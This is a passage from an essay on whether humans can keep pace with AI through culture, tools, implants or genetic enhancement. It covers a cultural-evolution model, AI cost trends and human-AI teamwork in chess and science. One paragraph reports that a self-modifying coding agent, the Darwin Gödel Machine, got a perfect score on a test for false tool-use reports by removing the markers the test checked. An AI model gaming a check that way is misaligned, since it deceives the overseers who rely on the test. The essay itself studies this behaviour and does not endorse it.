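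Zheng and Meister doubt that a faster connection would help. If the brain produces only about 10 bits of decisions a second, thumbs aren't the bottleneck. They suggest that Musk could just as well use a telephone. The results so far fit their view. Antipov gives Neuralink's record for cursor control as 11.32 bits a second, roughly level with ordinary mouse use, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts at 8 to 10. *Think Fast*, from the rival company Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits a second for that company's device. This shows that an implant can carry far more than a mouse, but not that a person makes 200 bits of decisions a second.

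Even if a person and an AI were perfectly connected, the AI would keep improving while the person stayed much the same. Unless the person contributed something the AI couldn't, an AI working alone would do the same job faster and at lower cost. Bostrom's uploads face the same competitive pressure, and they outsource one mental function after another until little of the person is left.

Millidge thinks even augmented people would survive only if they prevented large populations of independent AI agents from evolving, and hopes that implants would make people much better at coordinating to do so. Better coordination is a stronger argument for merging than speed, but it makes survival depend on restraining AI, which people might also manage without implants, using treaties and inspectors.

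### Getting around the limits

The engineer Douglas Engelbart described an alternative to changing the brain in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems by improving the whole system of a person, their language and tools, their working methods, and their training. He thought a new tool could change everything that depended on it. To show the effect of a worse tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and recorded how slow and clumsy writing became. If people had never had anything better to write with, he argued, they would have kept far fewer records, and commerce and government would have developed differently.

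Engelbart proposed that researchers first build tools for their own work, then use them to build better ones. In 1968 his laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and two people in different places editing a text together. These tools made groups of people more capable without changing their brains.

External aids compensate well for small working memory. Hardly anyone can multiply 4,726 by 8,319 in their head, but a child with a pencil can do it by working on a few digits at a time. Diagrams, algebra and checklists help in a similar way. Someone still has to understand how the parts of a large problem fit together, but good notation reduces how much they have to hold in mind.

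Counting bits also overstates how much slow output matters, because the effect of a message depends on who receives it. A general can move an army with one sentence if the officers know how to carry it out. An AI system that understood its owner well could do a year's work on a short instruction. But it might not fill in the details as the owner would want, and a faster implant wouldn't solve that problem.

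Firms and markets let people benefit from knowledge they don't have. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no single engineer understands all of them. Copper buyers respond to a price rise without knowing which mine has closed. *There are no free lunches* grants that no individual starting from scratch could have accomplished humanity's most impressive feats of thinking. So it is wrong to compare an AI system with one unaided brain, although AI systems can form organizations too.

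People can also check some work without following every step, which considerably raises the limit on how much they can check but doesn't remove it. A program can verify a long mathematical proof line by line, so a reader only has to understand the statement being proved. Auditors can examine a random sample. If 1% of 10,000 AI decisions are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a single decision among the 10,000 is disastrous, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it. Other AI systems could read all 10,000, provided they were reliable and didn't share the same blind spots. Many decisions, such as how to run a city, also have no short definition of success to check against.

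Culture and engineering help much less with training people and copying their skills. Calculators and specialization reduce what each person has to learn, but a child still needs about two decades to become an adult. Books copy knowledge, but every reader still has to learn it. A company can turn an expert's skill into software and copy that freely, but the copies are machines that may replace the expert.

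Implants wouldn't remove these two limits either. A person with a perfect implant would still have taken years to grow up, and nobody could copy them. Of the changes considered here, only uploading would allow copying, and nobody has uploaded a human brain. The kind of merging Musk proposes would mainly speed up input and output, and people can already work around slow input and output fairly well.

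### Implants and genes in 2026

Very few people have implants of the kind Musk has in mind. *Neural Implants*, a blog article, reports that fewer than 70 people worldwide had used an implant that decodes their brain signals. The figure comes from *On the Horizon*, an April 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office. The report lists faster learning and direct brain-to-brain communication among the things implants might one day offer. More than 200,000 people have deep brain stimulators, which send pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

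Neuralink has more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In November 2026, the company announced that US regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, may be eligible. Brain implants can help such patients greatly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used a speech implant for two years without researchers present and was able to work full time.

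Devices that send information into the brain are less advanced. Neuralink's Blindsight turns camera images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, which a blind person should see as spots of light. zhangguanghua (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* that Musk said on December 3 that the first human operation was imminent. These devices all restore abilities that most people already have, and none makes a healthy person better at reasoning or remembering.

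Genetic enhancement is closer to ordinary medical practice. Parents who use IVF can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. The expected gain over an average embryo, in IQ points, is roughly:

gain = 15 × r × E / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, r is the correlation between the genetic score and measured IQ, and E is how many standard deviations above the embryos' average the highest-scoring one is expected to be. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. With five embryos, E is 1.16, and a score with r = 0.22 gives a gain of 2.7 IQ points. With ten embryos, E is 1.54, and a score with r = 0.4 gives a gain of 6.5 points.

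Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect was advertising a gain of more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. Real gains may be smaller than the formula implies, because some scores partly reflect the homes that people with certain genes grow up in, and siblings share a home.

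Gene editing could in principle go further, since it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits. Every edit would have to be safe, and every variant targeted would have to cause the difference in intelligence, not just be correlated with it. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and most countries with laws on the subject ban such editing. Approved gene-editing treatments alter cells in a patient's body, such as blood cells, and patients don't pass the changes on to their children.

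Either method takes a generation to affect adults. A child whose parents chose an embryo today would turn 20 around 2047, and by then an AI lineage growing 50% a year would be about 4,500 times its present size. Few parents would use either method at first. If 5% did and their children gained six points each, the average for that generation would rise by 0.3 points, about as much as better living conditions used to add each year.

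### Useful, necessary, and still human

Changing the brain could still be well worth doing. If every child in a generation gained three IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would nearly double, and a world with nearly twice as many exceptional scientists might be safer as well as richer. This is compatible with the culture objection, which requires only that humans can keep up without such gains.

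Whether humans can keep up without changing their brains depends on what keeping up requires. If they must match AI systems at every task, they will probably fail, but so would people with six more IQ points or faster cursor control. If they only need to hold on to resources and make the decisions that matter most to them, they can rely on institutions and tools, as people with ordinary abilities always have. The main limit is then how much AI work they can reliably check.

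People who choose radical change may also have to ask what of humanity has survived. Moravec was content for machines to carry on human culture after human bodies had gone. kh, who wants humans to stay more capable than AI, considers in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* a future in which people have spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Someone alive today would find videos of that world baffling, perhaps as baffling as videos of a world run by alien AI. kh still thinks the galaxy-beings' world would be far better, because some of today's projects, such as research and raising families, would continue in some form, and people would have made each change by their own standards. To judge the result fairly, a viewer would have to work through those decisions in order, which might take a million years.

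kh admits that such a path could still go wrong, and the argument is much weaker if competition sets the direction. Millidge writes that in the long run it makes little difference whether unmodified humans compete with AI systems or with their own enhanced descendants, because selection bends values toward whatever spreads best. A person who has to accept an implant to keep a job isn't really choosing by their own standards, and a thousand such steps could lead to beings that care about nothing people care about now. Descendants who changed slowly and willingly have a good claim to count as human survivors, even if they look nothing like us. But if everyone who declined the changes died out or lost their say, the culture objection would have failed, because it was a claim about people with brains like ours.

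## Whether human culture can change fast enough

Cultural evolution is much faster than genetic evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if each generation passed on only one part in 10,000 of what it learned. But AI developers also pass on what earlier systems learned, so whether humans can keep up through culture depends on how fast humans and AI systems each improve.

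### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly a population adapts through natural selection, through inherited learning and through deliberate search. Their model is abstract, but birds can illustrate it. Suppose birds nest either in a valley or on a hill. In a dry year only the valley nests succeed, and in a wet year only the hill nests do. Each successful bird leaves m offspring and the others leave none. If p is the chance of a dry year and f is the fraction of birds that nest in the valley, then

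expected log growth = log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The formula uses logarithms because growth factors multiply from year to year. Growth is highest when f equals p. If 60% of years are dry, 60% of the birds should nest in the valley. A family that always nested there would die out in the first wet year. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a family loses by having the wrong f its growth regret:

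growth regret = p × log(p / f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Now suppose the climate changes for good, and the chance of a dry year rises from 40% to 60%. One bird in 10,000 belongs to a family that already nests in the valley 60% of the time. The rest still do so 40% of the time, which gives them a growth regret of about 0.081, or roughly 8% less growth per generation. The population can adapt in three ways:

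- Under Darwinian evolution, every family keeps its old behavior, and the population improves only as the rare family outgrows the others.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted birds also learn, and their offspring inherit the result. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. With λ at 10%, f rises from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and so on.
- Under agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted birds first try out several variants of their behavior. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it in this example. An evaluator keeps the best one, and learning then continues from there.

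Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations with these numbers. The table shows how many generations the population needed, on average, to reduce its growth regret to a given fraction of the starting value.

| Remaining growth regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

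Natural selection is slow here mainly because the well-adapted family starts out rare. It needs about ln(10,000) / 0.081, or 114 generations, to become as numerous as the others. Learning avoids this wait because every bird can improve. After 22 generations, about 10% of the gap remains, and since growth regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, about 1% of the regret remains.

Inherited learning doesn't always beat selection. In the long run, Darwinian evolution is slowest and agent-directed evolution fastest if

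λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the growth regret just after the change. Learning multiplies the gap by 1 − λ each generation, while selection multiplies the ratio of badly to well adapted birds by about e^(−Δ). Learning is faster if its factor is smaller. Here λ has to exceed 7.8%, so 10% is enough. With λ at 1%, Lamarckian evolution would need 223 generations to remove 99% of the regret, far more than the 145 that selection needs. Agent-directed evolution always beats Lamarckian evolution in the model, because it adds search to the same learning.

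More variants always speed up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. With twenty variants, the population needs 3.7 generations to remove 99% of the regret, only slightly fewer than with ten. If trying each variant uses resources, an agent that wants to adapt with as few resources as possible will try fewer variants on harder problems, where each attempt achieves less.

Fast search can also go wrong in this model. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly favors birds that nest in the valley 55% of the time. The searching birds then settle at 55%, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection eventually corrects the mistake, but the family that nests there 60% of the time now has a growth advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. Starting from one bird in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

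Lo and Zhao describe how a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Sakana AI's self-modifying coding agent, got a perfect score on a test for false reports of tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. Hanson describes a similar failure in human societies, cultural drift, in which norms change quickly but in directions that have little to do with survival. Faster cultural change therefore raises human fitness only if people can tell which changes help.

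### What still separates humans from AI

The model contains no humans, but people already use the two faster methods. Apprentices inherit what their masters learned, and engineers search deliberately for better designs. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel and used the results to design their next glider. So AI systems don't have a fundamentally better way of adapting, and their advantage must come from shorter generations, larger numbers, easier copying or faster spread of improvements.

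Generation length probably matters most. Lo and Zhao measure time in generations, which for AI means cycles of improvement. The 6.2 generations in their example would take about half a year if each lasted a month, and 155 years if each lasted 25 years. Halving the length of a generation doubles the long-run speed, while even an unlimited number of variants would not quite double the speed achieved with one, because each variant can close at most half the gap.

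Cultural generations can be much shorter than biological ones. Adults learn from colleagues, and companies release new products every year, so people can improve a tool without waiting for their children to grow up. Other changes do take that long. If a country reforms its schools, about 13 years pass before any pupil has had all their schooling in the new system, and decades more before those pupils run the country's institutions.

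An operator can put thousands of copies of its best AI system on a single question, whereas the world's roughly nine million researchers have different skills and work on different problems. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more to check the proof by computer.

Copying is AI's clearest advantage, since nobody can copy a trained person. But the copies don't learn much from their work. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. So most of what a lineage learns still comes from training, which people decide to carry out.

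Improvements in AI also spread quickly between companies. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, four companies' best models were within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a rating scale like the one used in chess. A 25-point gap means people prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time.

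### How fast AI is improving

In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents each.

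*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but finds that the newest models are getting more expensive to run because they are larger and do more reasoning. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports from Roodman's data that costs fall fastest just after models reach a new level of performance, by about 75-fold a year, and more slowly after two years. It also repeats Epoch AI's cautions that developers may train some models for the tests and that three years of data is a short record.

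According to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity in the century up to 1973. The table converts these ratios to yearly rates, assuming they compare compound rates of decline, and adds some measures of growth.

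| Measure | Change per year | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given AI benchmark score | Falls 13-fold | 3 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | Grows 4.6-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Grows 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | Falls 47% | 13 months |
| Cost of lithium batteries | Falls 13% | 5 years |
| Cost of electricity, up to 1973 | Falls 5% | 15 years |
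| World economic output | Grows 3% | 23 years |
| US output per hour worked | Grows 2% | 35 years |

The figure for AI agents comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the figure for chip sales comes from its *Trends in AI* (2026). The figure for agents grew faster than raw computing power because it also reflects better memory and faster links between chips.

### How fast people adapt

The table shows that human engineers can improve a technology very quickly. With unmodified brains and mostly without help from today's AI, they halved the cost of DNA sequencing roughly every 13 months for two decades. But a whole economy improves much more slowly than its fastest-improving product. When sequencing gets cheaper, hospitals still need nurses and patients still need time to recover.

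New technologies also take a long time to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 81% in 2019.

Buying a technology is often easier than reorganizing work around it. The economic historian Paul David described the problem in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the long shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came when they gave each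 machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work, which many didn't do until the 1920s.

Institutions vary even more in how fast they act. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but England didn't ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. By contrast, regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments faced a visible emergency and paid companies to start production before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

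A gradual loss of human resources to AI would probably look more like smoking than like Covid. There might be no sudden crisis to force a decision, and many people would be making money in the meantime. If the cost of a given AI ability falls 13-fold each year, it falls 169-fold in two years, so even a law that takes only two years to pass may rest on outdated assumptions.

### Why these rates are not fitness

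Neither the 13-fold improvement nor the 2% growth measures fitness, so comparing them doesn't show that humans can't keep up. The price of a fixed ability doesn't measure how many resources AI systems hold. If AI work becomes 13 times cheaper and customers buy 13 times as much of it, they spend the same amount as before. Benchmark scores also don't fully capture useful ability. When Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own office work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees.

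The capacity to run AI agents is closer to a measure of population. If this capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year while human resources grew 3%, the thousandfold gap in the earlier growth-rate example would close in less than five years instead of 17.5. But people and companies own this capacity and decide what it does, so much of its growth currently counts toward effective human fitness.

The growth may also slow. Sales of new AI computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt-scale data center also takes about two years to build.

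The human measures have similar problems. Output per hour doesn't show who keeps the output or whether the population will last. The 45-year lag is an average, so we can't infer much from it about what the fastest countries can do, though people in the slowest ones might lose their livelihoods first.

Even so, the difference is too large for poor measurement to explain. AI capacity doubles in months, while the human economy takes decades. Even if world economic growth doubled to 6% a year, a rate it has never sustained for long, output would take 12 years to double. Humans are therefore very unlikely to match current AI growth at their usual rate of improvement.

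If people only need to keep their resources and control of the most important decisions, they don't have to match AI's growth. But they do have to make a few changes in time, such as securing their energy supply or deciding which jobs AI systems may not do without human approval. A policy that slowed AI would give them more time to make these changes. Whether that would be enough depends on how early people notice the problem, and past success may make them overconfident.

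### The Darwinian honeymoon

*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that human progress is weaker evidence of a good future than it looks. At first, an economy or other growing system expands most easily by using creatures that already exist, and it gets more out of them by giving them what they want. This good period, the honeymoon, ends when something else eventually does the job better and treating them well no longer helps the system grow.

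The post's main example is the chicken. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, numbered perhaps tens of millions. After people domesticated it, the population grew a hundredfold, to maybe a billion chickens by 1700. The human population, by comparison, has grown eightfold since 1800. Domesticated chickens got extra food and shelter from predators, spent their days outdoors, and usually died faster and less painfully than they would have in the wild. Judging by the chickens' situation in 1700, one might reasonably have expected things to keep getting better for them.

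Farmers let chickens roam because they had no better way to keep them. Crowding spread disease, and birds without sunlight didn't get enough vitamin D. The chickens' freedom had depended on these problems, which scientists then solved with antibiotics, vaccines and vitamin supplements. Engineers mechanized slaughter, and breeders produced birds that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks. Many of these birds grow so fast that their legs can hardly carry them. The egg industry kills billions of male chicks each year, usually on the day they hatch.

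The post takes its figures from an AI model, Claude, and at least one is doubtful, though the argument doesn't depend on it. The post dates domestication to about 7,000 years ago, but bones from Thailand suggest it happened closer to 3,500 years ago.

Its logic is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose someone thinks humans are equally likely to keep their place and to lose it. They also think that centuries of progress would be 90% likely if humans were going to keep their place, but only 30% likely if they were going to lose it. After observing the progress, they should put the chance of losing at

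(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%

If the honeymoon argument is right, progress is about 90% likely whether or not humans eventually lose, because only a rich and capable society could build its own successor. Seeing progress therefore leaves the chance of losing at 50%, and is not a reason for either optimism or pessimism.

This argument applies only to successors that grow out of the dominant population's success. Mammals got their opportunity when an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, and that didn't depend on the dinosaurs doing unusually well beforehand. AI fits the argument better, because people could hardly have built it in the thirteenth century.

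### Objections to the honeymoon argument

One reader of *The Darwinian Honeymoon* objects that chickens weren't doing well even in 1700, because doing well requires security as well as comfort, and their owners could change how they were kept at any time. The reader thinks humans lack security too, because they depend on states and corporations that they don't fully control. On this view, people should ask how much control they have over what happens next, instead of extrapolating from past living standards.

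Another objection is that humans, rather than an impersonal process, decided how chickens would live. Humans can also make plans together, which chickens can't. One reader imagines people agreeing on a population size before their descendants run short of resources. The author concedes that humans are far more powerful than chickens were, and calls this the "big counterargument".

Another reply is that humans tend to solve their own problems. The author answers that any dominant population would do so until something displaced it. That answer goes too far, because it would count every human success as evidence of a temporary honeymoon. If people repeatedly limited profitable technologies that threatened them, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, that would be better evidence of security than rising incomes.

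Some versions of the argument predict that the human population will eventually catch up with resources and make everyone poor again, as the economist Thomas Malthus expected. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) points out that population surges when death rates fall, then slows as birth rates follow. It projects that world population will peak at about 10.5 billion later this century, and says that farmers can already feed that many. This is a good answer to the Malthusian fear about humans, but it doesn't apply to AI systems, whose owners have no similar reason to stop making copies.

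The chicken example also fits the fitness argument poorly, because chickens' lives got worse while their numbers rose, to more than 25 billion today. In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, published in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes judging progress by the quality of species from judging it by the quality of the lives they lead.

Horses are a closer analogy for displacement. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, partly because railways increased the amount of goods that had to be carried to and from stations. Tractors and trucks then did the work more cheaply, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. The sixty years of growth before 1900 were a very poor guide to what happened to horses afterward.

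The author says the point is only about how much to trust the record of progress, and doesn't claim that humans will share the fate of chickens or that AI will definitely outcompete them. But the author also makes the much stronger claim that being outcompeted is "the default outcome", barring something unprecedented such as permanent alignment or a stable world order. When a reader asked for a mechanism and a timeline, the author replied that the post was deliberately vague about them.

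The modest version only partly answers the culture objection. World population and child survival still show that culture can raise human fitness without changing the brain, but not that it will keep doing so once machines can do most of the work that made people valuable to one another.

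## What happens when AI can use the same culture and tools

Only humans could use bows, farming, writing and engines, so these inventions raised human fitness without helping the animals that competed with humans for land and food. But AI systems can use much of what people invent. They are trained on what people have written, and they can write code, operate software and use websites built for humans. A new tool may therefore raise AI fitness too, perhaps by more than it raises human fitness.

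### Who gains from an improvement

The culture objection also requires that the gains from better culture and tools go mainly to humans. The two-competitor model shows how large humans' share must be. In one case, human capacity is 20 billion, AI capacity is 30 billion and 6.7 billion people survive. Suppose a new technology then raises human capacity by half, to 30 billion, and AI systems benefit from it to varying degrees.

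| Rise in AI capacity | Human capacity (billions) | Pressure from AI (billions) | Humans in the end (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 50% | 30 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 4 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The technology does exactly as much for humans in every row. If AI systems can't use it, the human population triples. If it raises AI capacity by 80%, there are fewer people in the end than if nobody had invented it. As long as both populations survive, the change in human numbers is

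(rise in K_H − a × rise in K_A) / (1 − a × b)

Human capacity rises by 10 billion here and a is still 0.5, so people come out ahead only if AI capacity rises by less than 20 billion, or about 67%.

Farming mostly meets the condition, because AI systems don't need food. But higher yields also free up land, which its owner may rent to a solar farm that powers a data center. People who own no land might then gain little from the higher yields.

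Vaccines are an even clearer example of a tool that helps humans but not AI, since software can't catch the diseases they prevent. But humans have already made most of that gain. So few children now die before the age of five that preventing all of those deaths would raise the number who survive by only about 4%.

Property law protects anyone it recognizes as an owner. AI systems generally can't own anything in their own name, but companies can, and an AI system could run a company. The law would then protect the company's power stations from the public just as it protects people's homes from the company. For now, property law favors humans because they own nearly everything.

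Software probably helps AI systems more than people. An accountant uses one spreadsheet at a time, while an operator can have thousands of AI agents use the same program at once, and developers can train the next model on the program's code and manual. A better AI model raises AI fitness. It also raises human fitness if it designs vaccines or cheaper power stations, or if it makes people's work more valuable, but it could instead make that work unnecessary.

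### From complement to substitute

Two things are complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with ovens and bakers. They are substitutes if one can replace the other. A person can start out as a complement to an AI system and later become a burden on it without getting any worse at the job.

Suppose an AI system labels 100 contracts as safe or risky, and a lawyer reviews its answers. The lawyer corrects 45% of the AI's mistakes but overrules 5% of its right answers. Working alone, the lawyer would label 75 of the contracts correctly.

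| AI alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Lawyer and AI together | Compared with the lawyer alone | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 80 | +5 | +5 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 90 | +15 | 0 |
| 98 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 94 | +19 | −4 |

When the lawyer corrects the weakest AI's work, the number of right answers rises by ten. It stays the same for the second AI and falls by four for the third. This is because a better AI makes fewer mistakes for the lawyer to fix and gives more right answers that the lawyer can wrongly change.

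*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) defines augmentation as the gain from a person and AI working together over the person alone, and synergy as the gain over whichever of the two does better alone. In the example, augmentation is greatest in the last row, where the lawyer makes the result worse than the AI's alone. A study that only compares people with and without AI could therefore report its largest gains in cases where an employer would do better to use the AI alone.

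Wages make that moment come sooner. If each right answer is worth $10 and the lawyer charges $50 for the batch, hiring the lawyer is profitable only if it adds more than five right answers. Once the AI gets 80 right on its own, the lawyer would still raise the total to 85, but the five extra answers would only cover the fee.

The lawyer could stay useful for longer by overruling the AI only when it was likely to be wrong, but someone would have to know when that was.

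### Twenty-eight years of chess with computers

Chess players have been teaming up with computers for longer than almost anyone. In 1998, former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program, or engine, during the game. Later "freestyle" tournaments were open to humans, engines, and "centaurs", humans who made the final decisions with an engine's help. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although engines alone could already beat the best humans. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone.

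To find out where such gains come from, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired two chess programs: Maia, which imitates strong amateurs, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself. When the two picked different moves, a third program, the manager, chose which one to play. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored at most 50% with a strong engine as manager, and 54% with a manager trained only on the results of the team's games. With an idealized manager that could play out both moves in advance, the team scored 80%.

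The researchers then replaced Leela with much stronger versions. Neither realistic manager could make the team better than Leela alone, but the idealized one still could. The weaker player evidently still had the better move at a few important moments, but the realistic managers couldn't tell when. If the same holds for people who work with AI, they may still have something to add long after we stop finding ways to use it.

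In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how little the human contributes now. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. As late as 2017, Edwards beat the Russian champion with a prepared move that people and engines had overlooked because it seemed to lose a piece. Engines based on neural networks have since made such discoveries very hard.

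In August, Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws. Both sides have excellent engines, and perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw anyway, so the draws don't show that people make engines play worse. But even with days for every move, some of the most dedicated players in the world can hardly add anything to their engines' play that wins a game.

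The human skills that were useful in chess changed before they faded. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, in which ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once players had strong engines, while skill at choosing and tuning the engines became important. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to remain useful for higher-level work such as setting goals and dealing with exceptions. This may well happen in many jobs, but AI systems can also learn to choose and tune software.

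People can also learn from AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues found chess ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better. This added ideas to human culture that no human had thought of, but it didn't close the gap with the engines, because the grandmasters could learn only a small part of AlphaZero's knowledge.

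### Human–AI teams in other work

Most jobs lack chess's fixed rules and clear winners, so chess alone is a poor basis for generalizing. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People did better with AI than without it, but human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that it mattered which one was stronger. Teams beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was.

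Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

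If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A loss of 0.35 puts the average team below about 64% of the results the better member achieves alone. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margin of error is wide enough that it may not have grown.

Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI explained its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns may have other causes. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments also used models weaker than today's.

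The researchers divided the labor this way in the study itself. They set the rules in advance, and AI agents searched 15,495 records, read the promising papers and kept 420. The humans checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They decided what to study and how, but would not have had time to do the reading themselves.

Science looks more favorable for people, at least so far. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists and analyzed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to later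 stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time use more than a quarter of it to check AI output, which would be nearly two hours a week for someone who saves seven. Computers can check mathematical proofs, but testing a prediction about a protein requires making the protein and trying it in living cells.

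Work that scientists can't check quickly may pile up. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) followed three teams that worked with AI under time pressure. The teams logged 33 interactions with AI. They accepted one result and modified five, but recorded no decision about the other 27. All three complained that they couldn't take in the output fast enough, and two cut back on AI when important decisions came up. The experiment was tiny, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the result, but it illustrates how limited attention can reduce the benefit people get from AI.

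OpenAI's own researchers also found that scientists were closely involved when they used ChatGPT. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required expertise.

People still complement AI in much of science, because AI has made ideas easy to produce while experiments and trustworthy checks remain scarce. For now, that scarcity makes skilled experimenters more valuable, but it also gives companies a strong reason to automate laboratories. Automated laboratories can currently handle mainly some chemistry experiments.

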